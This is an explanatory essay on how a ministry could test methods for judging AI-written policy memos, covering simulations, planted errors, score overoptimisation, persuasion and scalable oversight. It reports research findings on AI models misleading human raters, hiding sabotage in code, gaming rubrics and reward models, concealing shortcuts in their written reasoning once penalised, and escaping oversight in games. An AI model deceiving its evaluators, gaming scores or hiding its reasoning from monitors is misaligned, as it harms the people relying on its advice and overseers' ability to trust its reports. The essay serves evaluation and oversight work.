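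Models may already have read how to win an exercise used to test them. Allen and McDonald asked six models about their exercise by name, and four gave detailed explanations, so they renamed the company, its technologies and its markets, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six gave useful information about the renamed version.

The final score was an average of total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, each scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average of 249 MBA students. Models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than both the earlier models and the students, partly because they favoured the established battery and invested too little in its replacement. These models are now outdated, so the ranking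 is mostly of historical interest.

The study is still useful as a test of other evaluations. Allen and McDonald compared the results with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and LM Arena, where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Older models with higher GPQA scores tended to do better in the simulation, but among the newest models this relationship reversed. The relationship with LM Arena also levelled off or reversed. Someone who used either ranking to choose among the strongest models could easily have picked one that did badly in the simulation.

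The ministry could test its own methods in the same way. Each model had to explain its strategy every year, so a panel or a model judge could rate those explanations without seeing the results. If the ratings didn't predict which companies did well, the ministry would have a strong reason to doubt the same panel's or judge's rating of the memo.

However, the people who built the test decided what counts as doing well. GPT-5 would have looked much better on profit alone, and the instructions didn't tell the models which results would count. Telling them to focus on the new technology helped GPT-5 only slightly, and it made o3-mini overinvest and get fired early. The simulation's designers also decided that sales of the established battery would fall around the fourth year and that patient investment in the new one could pay off. The students were taking a course on this kind of disruption.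 A method that predicts success in Back Bay Battery may therefore partly measure agreement with one theory of innovation.

I think failing such tests is stronger evidence about how a method will do on long-range questions than passing them. A method that can't rank plans when the results are available is unlikely to do better on a ten-year memo. Passing shows only that a method works with fixed rules and feedback every year, while the ministry has to make one large commitment and live with it as laws, prices and governments change.

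Sorting old questions by how long they took to resolve would help. Suppose a method's scores correlate with outcomes at 0.6 for questions that resolved within a month, 0.5 for those that took a year and 0.3 for those that took three. The ministry would then have little reason to rely on the method for 2036. A correlation that stayed near 0.6 would be encouraging, but extending that result from three years to ten would still be a guess. Neither result would show whether the method can judge how much control over patient records is worth.

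### Planting errors

Planted errors are useful on questions without an outcome, because an evaluator can know that an argument contains a mistake without knowing whether its conclusion is right. Officials would start with analyses that experts consider sound and put one error into each. The errors should vary in how much understanding it takes to notice them.

| Error planted in the memo | What it takes to catch it |
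|---|---|
| 21 of the thirty projects stayed within budget, instead of 18 | Opening the audit |
| The expected cost of building is 150 million, instead of 160 million | Repeating the calculation |
| The summary leaves out the computing centres that went over budget | Knowing what the audits contain |
| Falling chip prices reduce the cost of renting but not the cost of building | Understanding why both options depend on chip prices |

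An average over all four kinds could mislead. A method that always catches the first two and never the last two would find half the errors but would not help with the reasoning. The rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* failed a test of this kind, since deleting the most important recommendation from a medical answer lowered its score by less than one point.

The untouched copies matter because an evaluator who objects to everything will catch every planted error. Elasky and colleagues note that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but that critics sometimes invent problems. They also explain that accepting a wrong answer in training teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A ministry that reads a single memo may weigh the two mistakes differently, since a false alarm could make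 it drop a good plan.

Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are about 80% of the total, so the memo had about 15 real errors and about 3 remain. That assumption is usually too optimistic, because people plant errors they can think of, and the real ones that survive are often those nobody thought of.

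A strong model can plant subtler errors than an official can. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models hide a fault in a working program. The program still had to pass its original tests but give a wrong output on an input that the saboteur chose. A second model then inspected the code. More capable saboteurs succeeded more often only because more of their faults worked, and their working faults were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. This is limited reassurance, because Engels and colleagues say that many of the faults would be obvious to a person, and a misleading policy argument doesn't have to pass any tests.

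### Selecting for the score

An evaluation that works on ordinary memos may stop working once people use it to choose among them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable when people make it a target.

The simplest way to put pressure on a score is best-of-n selection. A model writes n drafts, a grader scores them all, and the ministry keeps the highest. Researchers describe the amount of pressure by the divergence between the selected drafts and what the model normally writes. To calculate it, place all possible drafts on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), so that a single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. If there are no ties, the best of n lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected drafts. Since log u averages −1/n for them,

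divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For 64 drafts this is about 3.2 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

Suppose one draft in 200 contains a trick that makes the grader give full marks to bad analysis, such as an impressive table of irrelevant costs, and no honest draft scores as high. An official who checks the grader on fifty ordinary memos will probably never see the trick, but is much more likely to end up with it when keeping the highest-scoring of many drafts.

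| Number of drafts | Divergence (nats) | Chance that the winning draft uses the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 27% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99% |

The ministry would take the grader's top-scoring draft from larger and larger sets and have experts rate each winner without seeing its score. If the grader makes only small random errors, the winners will keep improving, though by less than their scores do. If some trick raises a draft's score without making the draft better, the experts' ratings will eventually fall.

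Training a model on the score applies the same pressure more persistently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) optimised models against a proxy reward model trained to imitate a "gold" reward model, whose scores stood in for true quality. They could predict the gold score from how far the optimised model had diverged from the original. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n selection to improve the answers, and also to over-optimise them, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. Penalising divergence during training didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

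For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score follows the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy model. The gain peaks where the derivative, α − β − β log d, is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero when d is e times larger, which means about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Developers can't find that peak from the proxy score alone, because they need the gold score to estimate α and β.

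*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model, and finds that this formula fits them too. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data used to build the grader. Performance grows roughly with

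√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence. The formula fits the experiments very well, for both best-of-n selection and a form of training. It also implies that good graders get expensive. Once the data are the limit, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, to make use of twice the divergence, and performance then rises by only about 41%.

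Rubrics behave in a similar way. In a medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the training score and a stronger grader's score rose together until around step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, it had fallen to about 28% while the training score had climbed to 72%, so choosing a model by training score alone would have meant discarding the better one.

A training method can also lower the rubric score while raising an independent judge's score. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a method that relies less on the rubric score when that score seems untrustworthy. Compared with ordinary training, this method lowered the rubric score from 0.564 to 0.549 and raised the independent judge's score from 0.271 to 0.317.

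The independent measure has to differ substantively from the score. Mahmoud and colleagues got opposite verdicts from the same judges with and without the rubric, so a second grader using the same rubric would have missed the decline.

People can also game a score without training a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, selection and repeated changes to a prompt, and shows that each can exploit a different flaw in the grader. A ministry that never trains a model could still optimise heavily for its rubric's score if officials keep rewriting their instructions until the memo passes.

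### When the score is people's approval

Expert ratings and debate verdicts are also scores, and a model can learn to raise them without being right more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared people's verdicts with known correct answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In programming tasks, models learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. The training methods were standard and weren't intended to make the models deceptive. The models are now old, but the same thing could happen whenever raters reliably miss some kinds of error.

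Allen and McDonald describe a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group that comes closer to the ministry's problem. Consultants worked on a business case that was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet their write-ups were rated higher for quality. A panel that rated only the write-ups would have preferred the group that gave worse advice.

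*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion on a much larger scale. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

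The AI systems seem to have won mainly by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

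These were online participants in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, so an expert who can consult the audits should do better. But knowledge helped only a little in the study, where the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

Five to ten months later, the effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The ministry could ask its panel to rate the memo again after a few months, but that wouldn't separate good arguments from bad ones, because people forget both. A better test would be to give the panel two equally long versions of the memo, one with twenty accurate claims and the other with those twenty plus twenty false ones. If the panel rates the second version higher, it is rewarding the number of claims.

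### Scoring the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator may want to score that reasoning too. Doing so can cause problems, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

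The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

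Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20 of the ministry's memos, for example by copying a cost estimate from a press release instead of calculating one. An official who reads the reasoning and rejects every memo where it mentions the shortcut would catch about 18 at the first rate and 13 at the second. At the second rate the reasoning would look cleaner, but about seven bad memos would get through instead of two.

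We can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be in other models. Still, I think officials should treat the memo's argument and the model's working notes differently. The argument is part of the advice, so experts should rate it. The notes are useful as evidence of how the model reached the advice, and they are more likely to remain useful if nobody rewards or punishes the model for what it writes there. This applies to selecting drafts as well as to training. If an official asks for fifty drafts and discards every one whose notes mention a shortcut, the remaining drafts will include all those in which the model took a shortcut without mentioning it.

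### Widening the gap on purpose

A method that works when experts judge a weaker model may fail when the model is more capable than they are. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to study this problem before it arises. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know still more check the results. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried it with question answering in 2022.

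The ministry could have junior officials judge technical claims in old memos, first alone and then with help from a debate or a critic. Suppose they judge 60% of the claims correctly alone and 75% with help, while senior engineers judge 90% correctly. The method has then closed half of the gap between the juniors and the engineers, (75 − 60) / (90 − 60). If the juniors become more confident but stay at 60%, the method has failed, and the ministry could not detect this without the engineers.

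Models can also stand in for the non-experts, as weaker models did when they judged the debates run by Elasky and colleagues. In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones.

Engels and colleagues measured how success changes as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

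1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a player is capable enough to understand it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and finally levels off.

The table gives their estimates for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

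| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with the rates in the other games, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the others. More encouragingly for debate, judges improved with general ability on the main set of questions, while debaters' ability to mislead them stayed about the same. On another set, neither changed much. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors.

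The estimates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose the gap is 400 points and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game.

| Steps of 400/n points each | Overseer's chance if the game favours neither side | Overseer's chance if it has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
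|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% |

An intermediate model can help the ministry supervise a very capable adviser if checking an analysis is much easier than faking one. If the two are about equally hard, the intermediate model only adds another way for supervision to fail. Nobody has measured which is true for policy memos.

Engels and colleagues warn that their games are simple, that they told models to deceive instead of training them to, and that errors in real oversight may accumulate across steps. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. The most useful part is their approach, which varies the size of the gap and measures how quickly success declines. An evaluation method that is 85% accurate with a small gap and 60% accurate with a larger one is probably a worse choice for the ministry than one that stays at 75%, because the gap will keep growing.

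Sandwiching becomes harder as models improve, since it needs experts who can still tell when the model is wrong. Once they can't, the ministry could use weaker judges, for example by giving the memo to officials who haven't read the audits and having colleagues who have read them check the verdicts. This imitates a gap in knowledge. A gap in reasoning is harder to imitate with people, because the officials could still follow the argument if they had the audits. Small models are better stand-ins for judges who reason less well than the model, although they may fail in different ways from an official judging a model that reasons better than anyone in the ministry.
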